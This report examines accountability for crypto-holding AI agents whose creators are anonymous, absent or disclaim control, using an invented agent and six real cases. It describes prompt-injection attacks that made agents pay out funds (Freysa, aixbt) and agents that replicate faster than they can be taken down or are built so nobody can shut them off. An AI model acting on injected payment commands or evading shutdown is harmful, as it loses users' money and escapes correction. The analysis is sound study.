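# Accountability for AI Systems That Hold and Move Money When Their Creators Are Anonymous or Absent

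## How does an AI system come to hold money, and who can control it?

Some AI systems hold cryptocurrency and use it to trade, tip strangers and pay for services without a person approving each payment. The people who launched them are sometimes anonymous or gone, and sometimes say they can no longer control them. When such a system causes a loss, the injured party needs someone who can explain what happened, put it right and bear any penalty. Whether such a person exists depends partly on law and partly on how the system was built, which determines who can still control it after launch.

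### From a ledger entry to a payment

A public ledger, or blockchain, is a record of transactions that anyone can read and that many computers, called nodes, each keep in full. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that nobody can erase or change an entry once a consensus of nodes has accepted it. Nobody can halt a transfer without controlling most of the nodes. The ledger lists addresses and balances but no names.

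Spending from an ordinary address requires signing a transaction with the matching private key. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, this key is a random number of 64 hexadecimal characters. Software computes a public key from the private key and an address from the public key, and nobody can reverse the calculation. This lets the nodes check that the right key produced a signature without seeing the key. The developer guide *Ethereum accounts* explains that the funds always stay on the ledger and a person holds only the key. The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines a wallet as the software or hardware that stores private keys and signs transactions for a user. So "the agent has a wallet" means that a program can obtain signatures made with a private key.

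Ethereum also has accounts with no private key, called smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold a balance and pay out by its own rules. It acts only when a transaction calls it. Its code cannot change after launch, but the code may reserve certain powers for one key, called an admin key, which can then be used to pause payments or redirect calls to a newer contract, for example.

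Tokens are tradable units. On Ethereum, a smart contract issues and counts them. Some tokens, called stablecoins, track the dollar. Others are "meme" tokens, whose price depends on little besides attention. Stablecoins show how reserved powers work in practice. Two of their main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research initiative IC3.

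An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, nowadays usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. One of the tools can be a wallet. The model itself only produces text, so a chain of ordinary software has to turn that text into a payment:

1. The server sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), saved notes from earlier sessions (the memory), a list of tools, and whatever has just come in, such as a message from a stranger.
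2. The model's reply contains a structured request, say "transfer 20 dollars in stablecoin to address A".
3. The surrounding software reads the request and builds a transaction with a recipient, an amount and a serial number that stops anyone from replaying it.
4. A check may follow: a spending cap, a list of approved recipients, a human who has to press a button.
5. The wallet signs with the private key. The model need never see the key.
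6. The nodes verify the signature and add the payment to the ledger.

In step 6, the nodes check that the signature is valid and that the balance covers the payment. They cannot determine whether a person, a model or a thief requested it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, identifies the central difficulty as converting a language model's output, which varies from run to run even on identical input, into an exact instruction that nobody can undo. Marino and Juels mention an agent that sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars instead of the intended 100-dollar tip.

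How much an agent can do alone depends on its design. Algithami distinguishes five patterns: agents that only read the ledger, agents that simulate or draft transactions, agents that execute under delegated authority, agents that sign by themselves, and groups of agents working together. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) uses a coarser scale, in which the middle level is "semi-autonomous" agents that transact within bounded permissions. The hard accountability cases involve the most autonomous agents, where no human approves a transaction between the model's output and the signature.

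### The parties behind one agent

It is natural to ask who "the" person behind an agent is, and usually the question has no single answer. There are at least seven roles, and one person may fill several of them:

- The model provider trains the AI model and often runs it as well, answering requests over the internet.
- The framework author writes the reusable software between model and wallet. AgentKit, from the exchange Coinbase, and ElizaOS are two such frameworks.
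- The creator designs and launches the particular agent.
- The operator runs its servers, accounts or keys today, and may be someone other than the creator.
- The keyholder can sign for the wallet.
- Token holders own units that somebody issued in the agent's name. Some of these tokens carry votes.
- The host owns the machine on which the program runs, typically a cloud company.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a similar list (principal, operator, model, wallet, policy layer, counterparty) in its comparison of AI agents with plain blockchain machinery. A framework author may not know that a given agent exists, and a host may know only a customer number. Outsiders tend to look for the creator first, but the creator may by now hold several of the other roles or none.

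### What accountability requires

Later writers on AI have adopted the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study in public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his or her actions to the forum. The forum may ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. But they must be possible, because otherwise, in Bovens's view, the actor is merely volunteering information.

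Bovens wrote about officials and agencies in the European Union rather than anonymous programmers, but his definition is useful for both. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies it to AI by having the forum question a party responsible for the system. He says plainly that without the last element, the sanction, there is no accountability. He also adds a step after the sanction, updating the AI, because the purpose is to improve future conduct. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, counts the standards of judgement as a separate element, and under its definition the accountability relation holds only when every element is present.

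Bovens separates transparency from accountability. Openness can supply a forum with facts, but it does not ensure that anyone in particular scrutinizes them, so a public payment record leaves most of his definition of accountability unmet. He also separates accountability from control, which means having power over something by any means, including direct orders. For an AI agent, the creator's power over the program is therefore distinct from the public's ability to hold the creator to account. An anonymous keyholder can have complete power over an agent's money and answer to nobody, while a named creator who has lost all power over an agent may still have to explain the launch in court.

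Outsiders can also rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He writes that a forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the whole, or each individual for their own part. An agent without a company behind it has no organisation to address and nobody at the top. Holding any member accountable for the whole would mean something like picking a token holder at random, and Bovens finds that approach hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions even when the members are civil servants. The remaining option is to judge people by what each of them did or could have done, which requires the forum to know what each person can control.

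### Four conditions that people run together

Talk of AI systems "without a creator" tends to lump together four situations, and accountability fails in a different place in each.

A pseudonymous creator acts under a lasting false name. Outsiders can question the creator, compare statements made under that name over the years, and stop trusting whoever uses it. Informal consequences therefore work up to a point, but a court has nobody to summon. Ledger addresses are pseudonymous in the same sense. Marino and Juels point out that an owner's identity can be revealed when they change cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because exchanges that follow identification rules know who their customers are.

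An anonymous creator offers no lasting name. There may be a wallet and a running program but no person to question. The forum that could demand an explanation still exists, but the actor who would have to give it is missing.

A creator is absent when they no longer control the agent, even if their identity is known. They may have died, walked away or lost the passwords. A living creator can still face questions and even penalties, but a penalty does not change the agent, so Kun's last step, the update, never happens.

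Some creators are named and publicly active but say that control has passed to the program or to a community. It is better to treat this as a claim than to call it absence, as people often do, because it may be false or true of only one means of control. These conditions can also combine. A pseudonymous creator can disclaim control, and an anonymous one can stop communicating, after which outsiders may be unable to tell whether the creator has died or is choosing to stay silent.

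### Points of control that can remain after launch

Holding the private key is the most direct way to control the money, because whoever has it can immediately send everything at the address anywhere. Algithami calls the key a bearer asset, in contrast to the access codes of ordinary web services, which an administrator can limit or revoke. A creator cannot easily prove they have given up the key, because it is a number that can be copied without a trace, and deleting a file in public shows only that one copy is gone. It is more convincing to generate a new key where the creator cannot read it and move the funds to the new address. This can be done in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. The hardware can sign a statement of which program it has loaded, a process known as remote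 attestation. Allen and colleagues note that users of a TEE still have to trust that nobody kept a copy of the private key. Other designs split the signing power among several people, or put the money in a smart contract that pays out only within set limits.

A creator can also design a system to keep a financial hold on it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements for agents that copy themselves. In the first, each copy has its own wallet, which leaves the developer with neither control nor profit. In the second, all copies share one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can stop their growth by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear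 first because developers can profit from them.

If a smart contract holds the money or issues the token, an admin key may let its holder pause transfers, create new tokens or replace the rules, depending on the code. This is probably the easiest form of control to give up visibly, because the creator can send a transaction that removes the privileged address or transfers the role to a group of voters, and the change appears on the ledger. A reader of the code still has to check that no other privileged function remains.

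The agent's program, however, runs on a server, off the ledger. Someone with full access to an unprotected server can stop the program, restart it with different code, and quite possibly copy the private key. If a trusted execution environment (TEE) works as intended, that person can do little more than shut the program down, but this is still considerable control. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that covers its own costs but depends on one host, and observe that shutting down the instance can disable it however much money it holds. A creator can give up the server by transferring the hosting account or having the agent pay its own bill in cryptocurrency. Either way, the host can still shut the agent down, unless copies of it run elsewhere.

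An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet also needs an account with the model provider. The account holder can switch models, lower the spending limit or cancel, and the provider can suspend the account. Because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions, the account holder can affect the agent's behavior as well as its spending. A creator can stop being the account holder by running an openly downloadable model on the agent's own server. An agent can also pay for its own model access through services that take cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter, which Qu and colleagues name, but it then depends on that service.

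The system prompt and the memory determine what the agent tries to do. Whoever writes "buy from this seller every morning" into the prompt directs the money without signing anything, though this control is easy to overlook because editing a text file looks trivial next to holding a key. A creator can give up control of the prompt by fixing it inside a program that nobody can alter unnoticed. Control of the memory is harder to give up, because an agent that learns from its conversations has to keep writing to it, which gives everyone who talks to the agent a little influence over what it does. Strangers sometimes gain a lot of influence this way. Marino and Juels cite the agent AIxbt, which sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency after the attacker injected a command.

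An agent's social media account can be worth more than its wallet when its income depends on an audience. Whoever controls the account can post as the agent, read its private messages, and promote or abandon a token. If the agent reads replies, the account is also an input channel. The creator can give the program the password and have it set a new one, but a person often keeps the recovery email or phone number, and the platform can suspend the account regardless of who has the password.

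The creator's own token holdings give influence through the market, and through votes if the token carries them, but no direct control over software. A creator with a large share can push the price down sharply by selling, and if the agent's wallet consists mostly of the same token, the sale also shrinks the agent's budget. The creator can also send the tokens to an address that nobody can use, lock them in a contract until a set date, or give them away. Outsiders can see these steps on the ledger only for the addresses they have linked to the creator.

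Four of these seven levers (the server, the model account, the prompt with its memory, and the social media account) are outside the ledger, so they can change hands without leaving a public trace.

### Autonomy and automation

Creators who disclaim control of an AI agent often argue that it is independent because it has its own money. Allen and colleagues list this inference among the misconceptions of the field and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, which they call intelligence autonomy. People who describe smart contracts as autonomous mean that outsiders cannot easily tamper with them, censor them or shut them down, which is execution autonomy. A simple smart contract has a great deal of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. A typical AI agent can work out a plan,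 so it has intelligence autonomy, but it has little execution autonomy because whoever administers its server can change it or shut it down.

A wallet lets the program pay without a human approving each step, but it does not improve the model's reasoning or make the server harder to switch off. Ordinary finance can also provide this automation, and Allen and colleagues note that AI agents already use it through conventional payment systems. They acknowledge one advantage of blockchain payments, which is that the network treats an agent's payment like anyone else's and is hard to censor. This makes the payment system robust but leaves the agent as fragile as before.

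Qu and colleagues might seem to disagree, since they call cryptographic wallets a necessary building block for agents that outlive their creators' involvement. They set out four levels. At the first, a human sponsor supplies accounts and computing power, and termination is trivial. At the second, the agent pays its own way, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where $R$ is its revenue over some period, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ the expected value of that revenue, and $C_{\text{op}}$ the cost of model calls, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period. At the third level it copies itself to new machines faster than anyone can take the copies down, or $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ in their notation. At the fourth it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.

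The two accounts are compatible. A wallet makes the second level possible, but one person at one hosting company can still shut down an agent at that level. Execution autonomy begins when the agent copies itself. Qu and colleagues acknowledge the "current absence" of agents at the top level. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the steps in replication but not the whole process, with identity checks a particular obstacle. These results date quickly as models improve, so they are weak evidence about what next year's agents can do. They are still relevant to agents already running, and a creator who claims that "nobody can stop" one needs far more evidence than a wallet address.

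### An invented agent: "I have no keys"

Suppose a creator under the pseudonym quill launches an agent called Magpie, which writes about digital art on social media and buys pieces it likes. Magpie's wallet holds $300,000 in stablecoins. Quill announces, "I have no keys. Magpie decides." The statement is true but incomplete. The program generated its private key inside a TEE, and quill never saw it, but quill pays for the server with a credit card and can edit the file that contains the program's system prompt.

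| Point of control | Who holds it | What quill can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | The program, inside the TEE | Nothing directly |
| Admin key | Nobody; the token contract has none | Nothing |
| Server | Quill, as the paying customer | Switch Magpie off |
| Model account | Quill | Change or cancel the model |
| System prompt | Quill | Redirect what Magpie does |
| Memory | The program, inside the TEE | Influence it by talking to Magpie |
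| Social media account | The program; the recovery email is quill's | Take the account back |
| Token holdings | Quill has 6 per cent of the supply | Sell, and move the price |

One morning quill adds a line to the prompt: "Support emerging artists. Spend 500 dollars a day on work from the following address." The address belongs to quill under another name. The line is consistent with the rest of the prompt, so the model requests the payment, the software in the TEE signs it, and the nodes accept it. On the ledger, the payments look like ordinary art purchases. At that rate the 300,000 dollars will last 600 days, and quill has not lied about the keys. A model might refuse an instruction to send everything to quill, and a daily spending cap would slow the losses, but neither safeguard would catch small, plausible purchases.

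The credit card gives quill a different power, because the host turns off the machine if quill stops paying. If the private key exists only in that machine's protected memory, the stablecoins then stay at Magpie's address permanently, where everyone can see them but no one, including quill, can move them. So quill can strand the money but can't take it directly. If the program had stored an encrypted backup that the same program could open on another machine, somebody else might revive it, and quill could only cause an interruption.

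In the terms of Allen and colleagues, Magpie has some intelligence autonomy and fully automated payments. It has very little execution autonomy because, although its key resists tampering, its purpose and power supply both depend on one person. In Bovens's terms, quill is an actor with a lot of conduct to explain, including each day quill reads about a bad purchase and leaves the prompt unchanged. The token holders can ask questions in a chat room and sell if they dislike the answers, which would cost quill some money on that 6 per cent. But nothing obliges quill to reply, and quill could easily drop the pseudonym.

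To make "Magpie decides" true in a stronger sense, quill would have to seal the prompt inside the protected program, let the wallet pay for the server, switch to a model that needs no account, and change the recovery email to one that only the program can open. Magpie would then still follow the instructions quill wrote, but nobody could correct them.

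## What happened when creators were anonymous, absent or disclaimed control?

Magpie is invented, but several real creators have been in a position much like quill's. Six cases have left enough of a public record to compare: Truth Terminal, Freysa, aixbt, Lobstar Wilde, Spore.fun (a platform that hosts many agents) and the agents of a company called iLands. The comparison covers who was known, what the creator claimed about control, which control points remained, how much money moved, what outsiders could check, and who answered for what happened. Most of the evidence comes from the trade press and from creators describing their own work, so it is more reliable about what people said than about who had which password.

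### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is the best documented of the six, and its creator was never anonymous. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other endlessly and published the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms. In one conversation the models invented a mock religion about an obscene image from the early web. In mid-2024 Ayrey trained Truth Terminal on his own exchanges with Claude. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, identifies the model as a version of the openly downloadable Llama 70b and puts the added training data at only 500 megabytes. Ayrey wanted the model to resemble him, but according to Solana's *Slop World*, a profile from March 2025, a coding mistake filled the training data with the messages that had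 made Claude refuse a request, and the result was more like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. Ayrey gave it an account on X in July 2024.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among the account's first few dozen followers. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* that the account posted that Andreessen was talking about buying the bot and releasing it. Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead, and the model replied with a budget for a better processor, further training ($10,000 to $15,000), "financial security" ($20,000 to $30,000) and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, a little over $50,000.

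The larger sums came from Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a token that an anonymous developer issued in October on a theme from the agent's posts. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) acknowledges this while calling the agent an "autonomous chatbot". The agent posted about the token, the price jumped, and holders sent it some of their tokens, out of gratitude or in the hope of another mention. A popular account on X then claimed that the AI was in effect worth $150 million, but that figure probably reflected the market value of the whole token, most of which belonged to other people. Ettinger put the agent's own wallet that week at just under $500,000, about one three-hundredth as much. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, gives a later value of $832,000, when GOAT's total market value was above $400 million. That total eventually reached $1.3 billion. Ettinger quotes a sceptic who pointed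 out that strangers had given the agent its tokens and it had not earned them by trading.

Ayrey did not disclaim control. According to Ettinger, he said that he had the log-ins for the X account but didn't post from it, that he had deleted two posts (both of them the obscene image), and that he monitored the output in real time to reinforce the model's learning. He told Agnew that he selects branches of the model's output, finds the salient parts, and works his way down towards novelty. So Ayrey did not write the posts, but he influenced which ones appeared. If a model produces two jokes and a post praising a token, whoever picks the third makes a decision that can move the token's price, even though the model wrote every word. Nobody quoted in these accounts alleges that Ayrey picked posts for gain. But he owned 1.25 million GOAT, according to the news site BeInCrypto, and an outsider could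 not have ruled out that he did.

Buyers were aware of the problem. GOAT's price fell by half in a day, BeInCrypto reports, after a typo in a post made people suspect that a human had written it. Ayrey blamed the typo on the model's limitations, and the price partly recovered. Buyers relied on his word both before and after the typo because nothing on the public ledger showed who had written a post.

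It is less clear whether the model could spend anything. Ettinger could not establish that the agent interacted with its wallet, and whoever controlled the wallet moved most of Andreessen's bitcoin through a series of other wallets. At that point, Ayrey was only planning to let the model see its balance and act on it. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which he says that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a legal entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* describes a different arrangement, in which the grant went into a dedicated wallet that Ayrey could not reach directly, and withdrawals needed approval from both him and a "Truth Terminal council". This is weak evidence because the article is a rewrite of another outlet's report. The two descriptions may concern different wallets or different months, but in both, people approve the payments.

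By early 2025 the agent's holdings had grown to more than 500 kinds of token with a combined price of $43 million, according to CryptoRank, a crypto data site. CryptoRank adds that nobody could readily sell the tokens without destroying the projects behind them. This matters for nearly every sum in the history of these agents. Small tokens usually trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds some of the token and some money and sets the price from the ratio between the two. In the commonest design, a pool with $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars keeps the product $xy$ constant, so a person who sells $\Delta$ tokens receives, before fees,

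$$\frac{y\,\Delta}{x+\Delta}.$$

If a pool holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, the quoted price is one cent, and a holder of 40 million tokens appears to have $400,000. Selling them all into the pool would bring in $100,000 × 40/50, or $80,000, and would cut the price to a twenty-fifth of its starting level. A headline figure based on the last price can therefore be several times too high, and two honest reporters can give very different figures for the same transfer.

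Ayrey later sold the agent's holdings of Fartcoin, another token inspired by its posts. Fartcoin had reached a market value of $2.4 billion that January. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the sale was private and on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". The sale is the most direct evidence of who controlled the money, because a person found the buyer and negotiated the condition.

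Human control also seems to have tightened as the sums grew. *Slop World* describes how token promoters besieged the account, which once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. A hacker also gained access to Ayrey's accounts and, according to Ayrey, used it to cheat token buyers and gambled away the proceeds in online casinos. Ayrey built a filter that reduced the model's contact with the crypto community, and he mentioned material that he doesn't let it post. This is much more intervention than the two deletions of the previous October. In January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets the agent enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. He presents this as a step towards treating the AI as a sovereign entity. People with a complaint can now write to the custodians as well as to Ayrey.

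Truth Terminal had an actor, in Bovens's sense, who often explained himself, but only when he chose to. He answered questions from X users and gave long interviews, but left Ettinger's questions about the project unanswered. The buyers could judge him and sell, and they did so on the day of the typo.

### Freysa

The team behind Freysa, unlike Ayrey, launched its project without naming its members. Freysa was a game, released on 22 November 2024, in which an agent had a tool that could transfer a prize pool. Anyone could pay in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to send the agent a message, and whoever persuaded it to make the transfer won the pool. The price of a message rose during the game, reaching $444.36 by the end. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them got the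 agent to misinterpret approveTransfer, the function that released the money. The Block values the prize at about $47,000. The programmer Simon Willison puts it at around $45,000 in *0xfreysa/agent*, and the difference probably comes from converting ether into dollars at different times.

Outsiders could check more about Freysa than about Truth Terminal. Willison, who is sceptical of such contests when the prompt is hidden, notes that anyone could inspect Freysa's system prompt and source code. Players could read the instructions the agent was supposed to follow and see on the ledger that the prize had been paid. Published code does not prove that the server was running the same code, but players could hold the team to what it had published.

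The later rounds show that somebody was still running the game. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* covers two further rounds, with prizes of $12,920 and $20,843. In Act II, the maximum fee was lowered to $20. In Act III, the system prompt was hidden at first and gradually made public over seven days. The Block quotes the agent as explaining that the costs had scared off many people and that it had discovered the importance of "keeping my directive private". Both changes were to software settings, and a language model's account of why they changed does not establish who changed them. By quoting the agent as a spokesperson, the article left out the humans just where a reader might have asked about them.

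The humans also had a financial interest. In Act II, 70 per cent of the message fees went into the prize pool. If fees alone had filled the pool, players would have paid about $18,460, of which about $5,540 would have gone elsewhere. Both figures would be smaller if the team put in money at the start. The income was small, but the people who received it may have been able to change the game's rules.

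The team behind the Freysa AI game was eventually identified. GoQuant's *Eternis AI, the team behind Freysa AI, has raised $30 million*, a repost of crypto news, names the company as Eternis AI and lists its co-founders. A spokesperson for Coinbase Ventures, the investment arm of the exchange, said it had invested in Eternis as part of a $30 million round. Selini Capital confirmed buying into a round for Freysa's own token but would not comment on the total. The directory Agent Community places Eternis in San Francisco and dates its founding to 2024, the year the game began. An ordinary company was therefore behind the game, and its investors presumably knew who the team was while the players did not.

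Freysa is weak evidence of how an anonymous team behaves after a loss, because the aim of the game was to make the agent give its money away. The players knew this could happen, and the winner had no reason to complain. A dispute would have been a better test, for instance if a losing player had claimed that the prompt on the server differed from the published one. Until the company's name became public, that player could have complained in a chat group but would have had no named legal person to sue.

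### aixbt and Lobstar Wilde

Two other agents lost money that nobody had meant them to give away. One of them, aixbt, posts commentary on crypto markets, and the developer who answered for it uses a pseudonym. In 2025 it sent an attacker ether worth about $106,000. The developer said the attacker had got into the agent's dashboard, the control panel behind it, and issued the instructions from there. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to an injected command, which could be misread as a message in a public reply.

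Responsibility depends on which explanation is correct. If a stranger can get a model to send its money through public messages, the fault lies in how the model handles input, and the operator may have played no part in the payment. If the instruction came through a dashboard, the attacker used access built for the operator. In that case the agent did not have sole control of its money, because the operator could have ordered the same payment. The ledger would show a valid signature, a recipient and an amount under either explanation. Outsiders learned of the dashboard from the developer and could not readily verify it. The developer did respond, but under a pseudonym that a court could not use to summon them.

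In February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde transferred tokens by mistake, with no attacker involved. One account valued them at about $441,000, and this appears to be the oversized tip that Marino and Juels value at $450,000. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price. Selling that many tokens into the pool quickly would have lowered the price, so the recipient could probably have realised only part of that sum. The number of tokens transferred is more certain, since anyone can read it on the ledger.

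A named developer explained the error in public. From the ledger's record of the transfer alone, an observer could not have told whether it was a mistake, a gift, a theft or a developer paying a friend. A named person's explanation can at least be compared with later statements and other people's evidence, and that person has a reputation to lose. But for outsiders to confirm the developer's account, the developer would have to release the agent's internal records, meaning the prompt, the model's replies and the calls to the wallet, which are all stored on somebody's server.

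### Spore.fun

In the cases so far, a person could intervene in the system. Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, is designed to prevent that. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) names its developer as Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a project that supplies computing in TEEs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun's agents as having their own wallets and social media accounts, issuing tokens to pay for their running costs, and launching successor agents. In the kind of system the paper envisages, the private key never leaves the TEE, and even the deployer cannot inspect the agent's state.

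The breeding rules depend on a token's fully diluted valuation, which is its current price multiplied by the total number of units that will ever exist. When an agent's token reaches a valuation of 500,000, the agent may launch two children. Holders of the parent's token vote on proposals that set the children's characteristics and purpose. An agent whose valuation falls below a certain level "dies", and whatever is left in its wallet returns to its parent.

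Under these rules, token traders have a good deal of influence, and it can be cheap to use. In a pool like the one described above, multiplying the price by $r$ requires a buyer to add $y(\sqrt{r}-1)$ dollars, where $y$ is the money already in the pool. Suppose an agent's token has a valuation of $250,000 and its pool contains $20,000. Doubling the price takes about $8,300, which would raise the valuation to $500,000 and trigger two births. The buyer could then vote on what the children are for. This example is hypothetical, but Hu and Fangting cite a field study of Spore.fun that found opportunistic exploitation of the platform's mechanics, along with survival and extinction under market pressure and growing differences in behaviour among descendants.

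Hu and Fangting conclude that responsibility for agents built this way spreads thinly over the companies that supply the model and the hardware, the networks that provide the computing, and the people who hold the tokens. They say that none of these parties can look inside the TEE or stop the agent. The first claim is plausible if the hardware works as intended, but the second is harder to accept for Spore.fun as it ran. Whoever owns the machine can still switch it off. Chaffer and colleagues also give the breeding threshold as "currently" 500,000, which suggests that somebody could change it, and whoever sets the threshold for death decides which agents keep running.

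The creator was known, and although he may well have been unable to reach the money in any one agent's wallet, he had designed the environment the agents ran in. Quill's arrangement for Magpie was similar on a smaller scale, because the key was sealed but a person could still change the environment around it. Neither account describes a buyer who lost money and demanded an explanation, so nobody has tested whether the platform's developer would take responsibility for a particular agent or say it had acted alone.

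### Agents whose creators have died

Hu and Fangting also ask what happens when such an agent loses its principal, their term for whoever funds it, sets its objective and answers for it. They list three ways this can happen: the principal dies, loses the keys, or is a DAO (a group that governs through token votes) whose members stop participating. The ledger doesn't show the change, and the program keeps running and making payments from its wallet. But nobody is left to notice or correct drift in the agent's behaviour, which can occur when its memory fills with new material or somebody replaces the underlying model. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

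They also point out that an agent without a principal freezes when it can no longer pay for its next transaction, and anybody who tops up the wallet, even decades later, can restart it. An ordinary abandoned program on a rented server, by contrast, disappears when the hosting bill goes unpaid. Restarting the agent is possible only if its program and memory still exist somewhere, which the blockchain does not guarantee for the parts that run off it.

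The paper is openly speculative design. Its artefact is a fictional technical standard dated 2035, which includes an invented bereaved family with a death certificate and a court order but nobody to serve them on. Hu and Fangting write that a single immortal agent without a deployer would be enough to make the category real. They cite Spore.fun as evidence that the components exist, but it had a living developer. The death of a creator therefore remains a reasoned worry about agents like these and has not happened to any of the six.

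### iLands

The most recent case involves the smallest sums. In September 2026, Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* reported that the magazine Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from senders who said they were AI agents and wanted money. They had human names and said they came from iLands, a company that calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Some offered to write articles for a fee, while others offered fact-checking or the chance to name any street on Earth.

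One agent, "Yun", wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It said it ran on an internal token budget that shrank with every action, and it called looking for work "a survival mechanic". By Yun's own account nobody had paid it, so no movement of money is documented.

iLands belongs in the comparison because it turns the usual claim around. Creators in this field have tended to advertise how independent their agents are. Yun's emails advertise dependence, and the dependence appears to be something that people designed. An "internal" budget is presumably one that the platform keeps on its own books, and then the platform could refill it, slow the drain or remove it altogether. The recipient of an email can't check any of this. There is no wallet address to look up and no way to find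 out whether an agent with an empty budget really stops. The recipient cannot tell, either, who chose the child's picture. In a "user-generated" network it might have been a user whose name appears nowhere, or the company's software, or the model.

Users can at least question the company that hosts the agents, while Freysa's players at first had no company to question. But if users made the agents, the company can reply that those users are responsible, and they may be anonymous. Social media also has known hosts and unknown creators, but here people are being asked for payment as well.

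### The cases compared

| Case | Who was known | Claim about control | Control that remained | Money | What outsiders could check | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal (2024–25) | Named creator | Model writes, creator supervises | X log-ins, choice of output, wallet | Grant of about $50,000; donated tokens with a paper value of up to $43 million | Balances and transfers; not who wrote a post | The creator, when he chose to |
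| Freysa (2024) | Anonymous team, later linked to Eternis AI | Agent decides whether to release the prize | Fees, prompt and rules between rounds | $45,000–47,000, then $12,920 and $20,843 | Code, prompt and payout in the first round | Agent quoted as spokesperson; no dispute arose |
| aixbt (2025) | Pseudonymous developer | Agent acts on its own | Dashboard that could order payments | $100,000–106,000 in ether | The transfer; not how the order got in | The developer, under the pseudonym |
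| Lobstar Wilde (2026) | Named developer | Agent transfers tokens itself | At least the records needed to explain the error | $441,000–450,000 at market price | Number of tokens and recipient; not the reason | The developer |
| Spore.fun (from 2024) | Named developer | Agents have sealed keys | Platform rules; token holders' votes | No agreed total | Token prices and transfers | Nobody yet asked, as far as is known |
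| iLands (2026) | Company; individual creators unknown | Agents must earn to keep running | Internal budget, presumably the company's | None documented | Profile page only | Unclear |

In all six cases an outsider could have written to a person, team or company, though for Freysa only after some time. The evidence also shows that people had working access to important parts of three of the running systems, namely Truth Terminal's choice of posts and its wallet, the rules of Freysa's game, and aixbt's dashboard. Lobstar Wilde's developer could evidently find out what had gone wrong, which is a kind of access. The only human influence that can be documented at Spore.fun is over the platform, and its agents' keys may have been out of everyone's reach. It is only a reasonable guess that the company behind iLands controlled the budget.

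Someone usually has access to an agent because people build agents that way by default. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes tee_hee_he, an experiment that tried to give a program permanent control of a social media account. It notes that in today's ordinary design, a human developer could control the memory, the surrounding software, the accounts and the model. Removing that access takes deliberate work on each of them. CryptoRank goes further and asserts that all AI agents have human-controlled wallets. Spore.fun is probably an exception, but the assertion has held up well as a first guess about an unfamiliar agent.

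The boldest claims that an agent was independent often came from people other than its creator. Ayrey said he supervised Truth Terminal, while his own funders called it autonomous and an enthusiast on X announced that Andreessen's grant would help it "escape into the wild". Anyone assessing a "hands-off" agent should therefore find out who described it that way, since its creator may have made a much narrower claim or none.

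Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these six are known because they drew publicity. Reporters write about agents when there is someone to interview, a very large sum involved, or both. If an anonymous creator launched an agent, said nothing and left, the agent would probably show up only as an address with some transactions, and people might never learn that it was an AI agent.

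## Does giving up control or staying anonymous end a creator's responsibility?

Most of the creators in these six cases kept some control over what they had launched, so outsiders can fairly ask how they used that control. It is harder to know what to expect of a creator who has given up all control or whom nobody can identify. Some of the reasons for building agents this way are good.

### Why a creator might hide or let go

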